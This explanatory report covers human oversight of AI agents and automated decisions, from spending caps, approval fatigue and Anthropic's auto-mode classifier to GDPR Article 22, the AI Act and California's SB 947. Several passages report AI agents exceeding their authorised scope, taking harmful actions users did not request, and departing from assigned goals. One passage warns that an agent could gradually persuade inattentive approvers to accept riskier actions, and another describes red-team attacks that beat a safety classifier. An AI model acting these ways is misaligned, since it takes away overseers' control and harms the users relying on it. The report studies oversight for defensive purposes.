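The simplest limit is a list of permitted actions. The agent gets tools for reading the stock records, searching catalogues and placing orders, but no tool for adding a supplier or changing bank details. Safin and Balta call the choice of tools the most direct way to control what an agent can do. They also recommend restricting how the agent can use the tools it has, which they call tool fencing. For example, the ordering tool can reject any supplier that isn't on the approved list. This check runs in the tool, so it works whatever the model tries to do.

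The spending caps need to cover a period as well as each order. If the agent could spend up to $100 an order with no weekly cap, it could buy $480 worth of gloves without asking by splitting the purchase into five orders of $96. The weekly cap limits its spending without approval to $1,600. If the manager reads the records every Friday, that is also the most it can waste on small orders before she has a chance to notice. If she reads them every four weeks, it can waste up to $6,400. Similarly, capping running time at twenty minutes a day would stop the agent from searching catalogues all night and running up a computing bill.

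The agent must wait for the manager's approval before it places larger orders. She reviews only four of the 40 orders each week, but they account for $2,400, or 62.5% of the spending. If she chose to approve every order, she would get ten times as many requests to check the remaining 37.5% of the spending.

Safin and Balta distinguish this sort of fixed checkpoint from escalation, in which the agent stops because it is unsure. Escalation produces fewer requests, but it misses mistakes the agent is confident about. The practice could use both, so that the agent also asks when the stock records don't match recent use. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public organisation uses an agent to sort incoming documents and send them to the right department. The designers considered having an expert approve each one. Once the sorting was accurate enough, they left that step out and sent an expert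 only the documents the agent was unsure about.

Some actions can also be held as drafts before they take effect. The practice could hold all orders to suppliers until 4 p.m. If the manager notices at 3 p.m. that the agent has chosen children's toothbrushes instead of adult ones, she can delete that line from the order, whereas at 5 p.m. she would have to arrange a return. Safin and Balta call this write staging, and it makes an action easier to reverse even if nobody has to approve it.

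A log records each order, its price, the stock figure behind it and who approved it. The manager needs it to find patterns of errors and explain them to the practice's owners, though it doesn't prevent errors. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, and someone has to read it.

Finally, the manager needs a way to interrupt the agent. A good pause button would block further payments and show her what the agent has left unfinished. Otherwise, she might not realize that stopping it halfway had left her with only three of the five parts of a surgical kit.

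A payment card that declines anything above $100 is a stronger limit than an instruction to spend no more than that, because AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026. She could write all these limits into the agent's instructions in five minutes, but they would be weaker.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish rules about how their models should behave when nobody has set a technical limit. In the September 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to act within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers what smaller goals an agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for clarification or approval.

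Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude not to take actions that the people it works for have prohibited, or would prohibit if asked. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, the constitution also encourages Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices easy to reverse. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

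Both companies leave much of the judgement to the model. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. Buying the wrong gloves for the dental practice is trivial unless a patient has a latex allergy, and the agent might know nothing about the patients.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software for its user, stops to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and sought approval or confirmation before an action in 11%. The higher rate on complex tasks suggests that the agent responds to difficulty, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary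 questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

### How users change with experience

In the same study, people let Claude Code act without asking more often as they got used to it. At the time, it asked before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions.

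Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company considers oversight effective if people can intervene when it matters, even if they don't approve every action.

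That explanation is plausible, but the figures may have other causes. People who trusted the product least may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from users discovering the setting.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean better protection from harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of the listed reasons are about getting the work done.

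Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, probably in part because nobody can practically approve each of several hundred steps. About 8,000 actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model classified each action in isolation, so it may have counted some tests as real actions and missed some human checks.

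### Why people wave prompts through

Until recently, Claude Code asked by default before writing any file or running any command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Users soon stop paying close attention to such requests, a problem Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

Suppose an AI agent asks a programmer for approval 100 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. She will see a dangerous request about once every ten working days. If she spends ten seconds reading each request, she will read for nearly three hours for every dangerous one she has a chance to catch. She would have lost nothing by approving the others without reading them, so she learns to click "yes" at once.

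Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. The company therefore gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

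The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers, since they weren't working on their own projects and could have guessed that nothing real was at risk. People protecting their own files might do better. But low stakes are a weaker explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, because the testers had nothing of their own to protect at the start of the session either. A growing habit of approving, or tiredness, is a more likely cause.

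Users approve plans less readily than permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and they concern what users want, which users know better than the agent does. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rejection rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

A similar drift can occur in a slower form of review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their last tenth, while comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

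The code may have improved, in which case approving more of it would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues didn't measure its quality directly and don't claim to have established the cause. But approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably more because of a longer queue than closer reading.

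Frequent approval requests can leave people less protected than fewer requests would. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. Feng and colleagues also warn that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to accept riskier actions.

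### Asking less often

Designers can reduce the number of approval requests without removing the limits on an agent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes measuring how many tasks an agent completes with at most *k* human approvals. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks with no approvals, and better planning raises that to 75 under the same security policy. Users then get fewer requests and lose no protection. The measure assumes that a person would approve the agent's actions, so it can show how many approvals the agent needs but not whether anyone would notice a bad action.

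Another solution is to have software approve actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made this approach, called auto mode, the default in Claude Code for several of its plans. A separate classifier examines each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In October, the company announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps.

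In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring their approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped very few more. Attentive testers could have stopped many of them.

Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison, and users can get more done with the product when they aren't interrupted. But the company hired Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, to attack the classifier. The improved classifier still missed 7% of these attacks. Apollo built them to find the classifier's weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in live use.

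Users can also confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated space where its actions can't damage anything outside. A sandbox works even when nobody is watching, but Anthropic notes that someone has to reconfigure it for each new capability. The dental practice's agent couldn't work entirely inside a sandbox because it has to order from real suppliers.

### Full autonomy and the cost of approval

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. As Safin and Balta summarise the argument, the risks to people rise steadily with a system's autonomy, and semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit because they preserve meaningful human oversight.

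Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. They use a scale on which a level 1 system achieves the goals it is given, a level 2 system adapts to changes around it, and a level 3 system develops its own goals. They call AI fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight. They argue that such a system could replace its assigned goal with one that harms humanity, and they cite experiments in which advanced models departed from their original goals. They also worry that AI systems learn bias and deception from human data, and that some of this may become visible only after a system is in use.

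They argue that this limit should remain even after AI improves, because some of their reasons for it don't depend on the current state of the technology. But better evidence that a system keeps to its assigned goals would surely weaken the argument that it might abandon them, even if some other objections remained.

Asking, however, takes up the user's time and attention. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes how reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when agents run for hours or several work at once. If eight agents each ask a question every two minutes, their user gets one every 15 seconds. She can hardly do anything else and is unlikely to read the questions properly.

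These positions conflict less than they seem to. Adewumi and colleagues support autonomous AI as long as people oversee it responsibly, without requiring approval at every step. The dental practice's agent buys toothbrushes without asking but doesn't set its own goals, so it isn't fully autonomous by their definition. By contrast, a level 5 agent in Feng and colleagues' scheme may still be pursuing the goal its user gave it. A ban on "full autonomy" would therefore cover very different systems depending on which definition lawmakers chose.

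Risk also may not rise steadily with autonomy. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and looked for serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found them in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The users who chose each mode may have differed, and a model graded the sessions, so the figures don't prove that auto mode caused the lower rate, but they fit the experiment with the testers. Removing human approval may add little risk if the person wasn't really reading the requests, especially if a better check replaces it.

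Approval still makes sense for severe or irreversible actions, where a person has to make few decisions and each one matters, but it is difficult to keep the number of decisions low. If the dental practice grew to ten branches with the same ordering pattern, its manager's four requests a week would become 40, as many as she would have had from approving every order at the original branch. She could share the work with the branch managers or raise the $100 threshold, but a higher threshold would let the agent make larger mistakes before anyone had to look.

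## Laws that require a person to decide

Unlike a practice manager who limits her own AI purchasing agent, a job applicant can't limit the software that an employer uses to rank her, so she usually needs a law to do it. Several laws now require a person to take part in automated decisions. They differ in what triggers the requirement, what that person must do, and what the affected individual can demand.

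| Law | What triggers it | What a person must do | What the affected individual can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A serious decision based solely on automated processing | Take part in the decision, unless an exception applies | Under the contract and consent exceptions: human intervention, a chance to give her view and a way to contest the result |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | A serious decision without meaningful human involvement | In most cases, nothing until she asks | Information, human intervention, a chance to give her view and a way to contest the result |
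| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | A system that the law classes as high-risk | Oversee the system, with the ability to override and stop it | Nothing under this article, though Article 86 gives a right to an explanation |
| SB 947 (California) | Discipline or dismissal that relies solely or primarily on a system | Corroborate the system's output | Written notice and a description of her own data |
| SB 1120 (California) | A health insurer's decision about whether care is medically necessary | Decide, as a qualified clinician | An independent medical review of a refusal, under older law |

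### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's main law on personal data since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's introductory paragraphs, called recitals, guide its interpretation and give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. A film recommendation would not normally have either kind of effect.

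The phrase "right not to be subject" left some doubt about whether the article bans such decisions or only lets people object to them. The difference matters because an applicant may not know that software rejected her, so she wouldn't know to object. European data protection regulators treated the article as a ban in their 2018 guidelines, and the EU's Court of Justice later agreed. An organisation that makes a prohibited decision therefore breaks the rule even if nobody complains.

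The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. For example, a national law might let a tax office issue routine assessments automatically. The article sets tighter conditions for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

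An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain its own safeguards. In each case the safeguards can apply after the decision, so a bank could refuse a loan automatically and involve an employee only if the applicant asked.

People subject to these decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under the GDPR's rules on access to data. The Court of Justice explained what this means in a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data. Giving her a complex formula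 wouldn't be enough, but the company might meet the requirement by telling her how different data would have changed the result.

A company that breaks Article 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is large enough for a big company to take seriously, and it gives companies more reason to argue that a decision was not "solely" automated.

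### When a score is the decision

One such argument is that the software only produces a score and somebody else decides. The Court of Justice largely rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to banks and other businesses.

A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her about her data and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that only the banks made decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so she sued the authority in a Wiesbaden court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

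The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The score therefore significantly affected the applicant, even though a bank sent the refusal.

The court interpreted "decision" broadly partly because a narrow reading would have made it hard for applicants to get an explanation of their scores. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, applicants would have to ask the bank, which generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but it would have had no duty to explain.

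The same reasoning could apply to recruitment. Suppose a company's software ranks 200 applicants, and a manager reads only the top 20 applications. She chooses carefully among those 20, but the other 180 are rejected solely because of their rank. A court might well conclude that the employer drew strongly on the ranking. But SCHUFA concerned credit scores, so a court would have to decide how far its reasoning extends.

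The ruling doesn't ban credit scores. A scoring company can still try to use one of Article 22's exceptions, and the Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid one. A bank can also avoid drawing strongly on the score by properly considering other evidence. "Strongly" has no numerical threshold, so a bank that departs from the score in one case out of ten can't be certain whether it still draws strongly on it.

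### What the Data Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data and technology. The part on data, often called the Data Omnibus, includes a new version of Article 22. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the text before it becomes law.

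Critics thought the Commission's version would reverse the article's starting point. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described the existing rule as a general ban with listed exceptions, and objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, also objected to moving away from a ban with limited exceptions.

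A list of permitted cases could have much the same practical effect as a ban with exceptions, if both allowed the same cases. But courts usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, so the choice between them affects how courts handle doubtful cases. The Commission also wanted to make the contract exception easier to use.

Cyprus, which then held the Presidency of the Council of the EU, circulated the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) on 20 February. In March, EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* went further and reported that the proposal to weaken the article was "no longer present".

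That was a little too optimistic, because the Council kept part of the easing in a recital. The Council of the EU's April note on the second compromise text, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the article would remain a prohibition with limited exemptions. But recital 38 would clarify that an organisation can treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract without showing that the decision could be taken only by automated means.

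Suppose an online lender employs enough loan officers to decide every application within three days. On a strict reading of the current exception, full automation isn't necessary, because the officers could do the work. Under the recital, the lender could still argue that it was necessary, because the officers' availability wouldn't by itself rule that out. The lender would still have to give applicants the safeguards, but it could more easily remove people from the original decision. A recital can't override the article it accompanies, though courts often use recitals to interpret unclear words such as "necessary".

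The Presidency also tried to reassure critics. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that the revised recital restated people's right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. By June, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the fourth compromise text left the recital and the amendment to Article 22 unchanged from the previous version. The note's list of ways the compromise would simplify the GDPR doesn't include automated decisions, so the Presidency apparently did not regard the amendment as one of its main concessions to business.

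On 22 June, the Council's staff sent member states' ambassadors a draft negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026). *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed their position. Negotiations will begin once the Parliament has agreed its position, according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times).

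The existing Article 22 still applies. If the final law follows the Council's June wording, the ban will remain, but companies will have a wider contract exception. The Parliament could still seek a stricter or looser text.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026. They let organisations fully automate most decisions that have significant effects, if they offer safeguards. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, and organisations may fully automate those only under limited conditions, such as explicit consent.

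For other decisions, the organisation must tell people about the automated decision and let them give their views, contest the result and have a person intervene. These rights resemble the safeguards in the EU's contract and consent exceptions. The main difference is that a British organisation doesn't first have to qualify for such an exception, although it still needs a lawful reason to use the data.

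Suppose a lender in Dublin and a lender in London both want software to refuse loans without a person looking at the applications. The Irish lender must first establish that an exception covers this. If none does, a person must take part from the beginning. The British lender can start if it has the safeguards in place, but a person will never consider a refused applicant's case if she does nothing after the refusal. The British design therefore gives most protection to people who understand the notice and have time to respond.

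The Act is clearer than the GDPR about token human review. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An employee who presses "confirm" on every refusal probably wouldn't count as meaningfully involved. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

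But the Act leaves open what would count as meaningful involvement. It doesn't set a minimum review time or specify what the reviewer has to read. Ministers can make regulations on whether particular kinds of involvement qualify. They could use this power to require reviewers to examine the evidence themselves, or to approve a quick check that a court might have considered inadequate.

The test also applies only to significant decisions. When the Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to select Universal Credit claims for review, its staff still decide what happens to the payment. A claimant using these rights to challenge the selection would have to show that being chosen for review is significant in itself. She might succeed if reviews often interrupt payments.

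### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to the risk they pose. Its high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, welfare, policing and border control. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and decide not to use the system in a particular situation. They must be able to override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The article also requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking. Another article requires organisations using the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

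The AI Act's oversight rules cover much of what a person needs for control, but they don't require her to make or approve each decision. An office could let its software decide 500 claims a day while a trained employee monitors the results and intervenes when she sees a problem. Article 22 of the GDPR could still prohibit that arrangement, because following the AI Act's rules doesn't make a solely automated decision lawful under the GDPR.

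Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Those areas include many of the settings where a false match would do the most harm.

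Article 14 concerns the system's design, so an applicant can't use it to demand that a person reconsider her case. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision significantly affects her, Article 86 gives her the right to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could help her challenge the decision under another law.

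Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed it through the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which it adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

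Even when Article 14 applies, a working stop button may not be enough. The claims manager with only four caseworkers left could press it, but 400 claims a day would then go undecided. The article doesn't require her office to keep enough staff to decide claims without the system.

### California's law on discipline and dismissal

California's SB 947, often called the No Robo Bosses Act, covers a much narrower group of decisions. It limits how employers, including public bodies, can use software to discipline or dismiss employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026.

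The law starts to restrict employers on 1 July 2027, according to the official digest of the enacted version in *SB 947* (2026), a page in the news organisation CalMatters' database of California bills. The digests of earlier versions gave no start date. California laws normally take effect on 1 January after the governor signs them, so a summary based on an earlier version could easily give the wrong date.

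The law defines an automated decision system as one that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. The National Law Review suggests that this could include productivity scores, attendance analysis and customer ratings. The law excludes spam filters, calculators and databases, among other tools.

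The law bars an employer from relying "solely" on a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If an employer relies on one "primarily", it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the system's output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

Suppose a warehouse in Fresno uses software to score its workers' productivity, and the system recommends dismissing a packer who scanned 30% fewer items than her colleagues last month. A manager can see from the scan records that the system added them up correctly. He could also look at the packer's personnel file, interview witnesses or ask her supervisor, who might tell him that the packer's scanner was broken for two weeks.

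The law lets the reviewer use either the data behind the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". This is a serious weakness, because the scan records will support the packer's low score however many times the reviewer adds them up. A reviewer who looks only at the system's data can catch a calculation error but will often miss a fact the system never had. The law would protect the packer better if it required at least one source of evidence from outside the system. The reviewer might still have to reject the output as incomplete or misleading, but only if he discovered that something was missing.

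When the employer tells the packer that it is dismissing her, it must give her a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also state that retaliation is illegal and name someone who can answer her questions. She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used.

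These rights could help her discover the problem with the scanner, but they don't include a right to appeal. The notice comes with the decision, so she has no guaranteed chance to explain before the employer dismisses her. Here she has less protection than someone subject to a decision under the GDPR's contract exception, who can demand human intervention and contest the result. But the California law requires corroboration whether or not she asks for it.

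The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate, order temporary relief, issue citations and go to court. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so a company that wrongly dismissed 200 people would owe $100,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. A large employer might find that cheaper than careful reviews. But public prosecutors can also sue for punitive damages and a court order, which could cost the company much more.

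Employees have no direct right to sue under the law. The National Law Review expects that some may try to use California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees enforce labour law for themselves and their colleagues. Once someone shows that an employer used a system in a dismissal, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. Shifting the burden of proof this way is useful because employees usually don't have the employer's records.

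A union can waive these protections in a collective agreement if the agreement does so explicitly, covers pay and working conditions, and protects workers against algorithmic discrimination. The law also has a limited exception for employers that need to use a system to comply with federal requirements on aircraft, national security, space or defence.

### How the California law became narrower

SB 947 replaced a broader bill that Newsom had vetoed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025). Senator Jerry McNerney was the main sponsor of that bill, which passed both houses in September 2025. He introduced SB 947 on 2 February 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026).

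The vetoed bill would have required employers to notify workers before using a system in a wide range of employment decisions, including pay and scheduling, and to tell job applicants if they used one in hiring. Newsom objected that these notice requirements were unfocused and would apply even to businesses using innocuous tools. SB 947 requires notice only after discipline or dismissal, and only if the employer relied primarily on a system.

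The legislature then narrowed SB 947 itself. In April 2026, the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) considered a version that also covered deactivation, in which a platform cuts off a worker's access to an app that provides jobs. That version would have given workers access to the data the system had collected or used about them.

Successive versions of the bill in the CalMatters database show that lawmakers weakened it. An early version let workers sue for damages, but a later one removed that right. Lawmakers then replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed deactivation from the bill. Both changes are likely to matter most to people who drive or deliver for apps. The bill also came to require a description of a worker's data from the last 12 months instead of a copy, and the Labor Commissioner could enforce the law but would no longer have to.

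Some of these changes have reasonable explanations. Raw data can reveal information about customers and colleagues, and workers flooded with notices about harmless software would learn to ignore them. But the packer could much more easily prove that her scanner had failed if she had its daily records instead of her employer's summary.

### Decisions about medical care

Another California law, SB 1120 of 2024, applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may determine medical necessity, and the law does not qualify this rule with "solely" or "primarily".

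The law also requires the clinician to consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor or other provider, the patient's medical history and her individual circumstances. It bars the software from basing its assessment solely on data about a group. If most patients recover from an operation in three days, for example, an insurer can't refuse a patient a fourth day in hospital for that reason alone, and the clinician must consider why her doctor thinks she needs it.

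Insurers can still use software to gather records and point out relevant evidence. The explicit ban covers refusals, delays and changes to care, which protects patients from the mistakes most likely to leave them without treatment. The law specifies what a reviewer must consider, but it sets no minimum time for a review and can't ensure that she reads the material. She may also be influenced by the software's assessment if she sees it first.

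### Decisions to use force

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, sets a looser standard. The 2023 version requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exemptions for some defensive systems. The department wrote the directive and can change it without Congress's approval.

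The United States and China made a more specific commitment in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has political weight, but it is not a treaty and includes no means of verification. It also leaves open how much software may do before that decision. For example, a president could personally order a launch because an automated warning system had wrongly reported an attack.

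Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014 but haven't agreed on a treaty. The convention's expert group is working on elements of a possible agreement for the review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a few military powers can block a binding result. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that called for further consultations but didn't ban any weapon.

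In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over limits Anthropic set on the use of its Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. The Pentagon held that the law and the military, not a contractor, should determine how it used the technology.

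In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

Both sides had a reasonable concern. Elected governments should not generally need a company's permission to make lawful military decisions. But the law left much open, and the directive's "appropriate levels" standard might not have excluded the weapons that Anthropic was worried about. A contract can fill such a gap for a while, but it binds only one supplier, and the customer can look for another. Legislation would apply to every supplier, regardless of who ran it.

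### The token human and the undefined word

A law that restricts "solely" automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. The benefits office with 500 claims a day would need 20 caseworkers to decide them all properly. One employee could approve all the system's decisions in about 83 minutes by spending ten seconds on each. If those approvals meant the decisions were no longer "solely" automated, the office could comply with the law for a fraction of one salary.

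Something similar has happened in health insurance. ProPublica (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that the insurer's doctors signed refusals of over 300,000 payment requests in two months after software had flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account and described the process as a way to speed up payment for routine procedures.

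European regulators' 2018 guidelines on the GDPR state that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The person reviewing a decision needs the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. It found that Uber hadn't shown that its employees' part in the decisions was more than symbolic.

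Courts can keep "solely" from being an easy loophole, but they need evidence about what reviewers actually do. A court could ask how long reviewers spend on each case, what they can see, how often they disagree with the system and what happens to them when they do. The drivers had the support of a union and a campaign group when they sued, and a person acting alone is much less likely to bring such a case.

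A token reviewer can also deprive people of rights they would have had if the decision had been openly automated. If a bank admits that its software decides, a rejected applicant can demand human intervention and contest the result under Article 22. If the bank successfully claims that an employee decided, she loses both rights, so a ten-second human review may leave her worse off than no review at all.

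California's use of "primarily" reduces this problem, since an employer can't avoid the law just by having a manager sign the dismissal. But the statute doesn't define the word, and the National Law Review predicts litigation over it. Suppose a manager reads the files of the five lowest-scoring people on a list of 100, then dismisses four of them and keeps the fifth, who had been ill. He could argue that the files were the main basis for his decision. The dismissed workers could answer that the scores were the main basis, because he never opened the files of the other 95.

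A court might ask which evidence weighed most in the manager's reasoning, or whether he would have dismissed the same people without the scores. The second test would better reveal the software's influence because it accounts for how the workers came to his attention. It would also cover more decisions, including some where the manager investigated thoroughly and had excellent reasons. The phrase "draws strongly" in the SCHUFA ruling left a similar question open.

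The employer's burden of proof helps an employee only after someone shows that the employer used a system. An employer that decides it didn't rely primarily on the software will not send a notice, so the employee may never learn that there was anything to challenge. The employer is the first to decide whether the law applies, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

California's privacy agency sets a more precise test in its regulations on automated decisions under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Complying with SB 947 doesn't exempt a business from these regulations. Courts could use the agency's test to judge whether a manager's review under SB 947 was genuine, but they wouldn't have to.

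Lawmakers could also base people's rights on how serious a decision is, regardless of how much the software contributed. Anyone dismissed after a software assessment would get a notice and a chance to respond, so an employer could not avoid these duties by adding a token reviewer. But employers would have to send notices about many harmless tools, which was Newsom's objection to SB 7. Limiting the rule to dismissals and other severe decisions would meet much of that objection. The person who hears the employee's response might still not notice when the system is wrong.

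## When human review changes the outcome

A law can require a person to review an AI system's decisions, but the reviewer controls those decisions only if she reverses the wrong ones and leaves the right ones alone. A reviewer who approves everything has no effect on the results, and one who reverses correct decisions makes them worse.

### When review reduces errors

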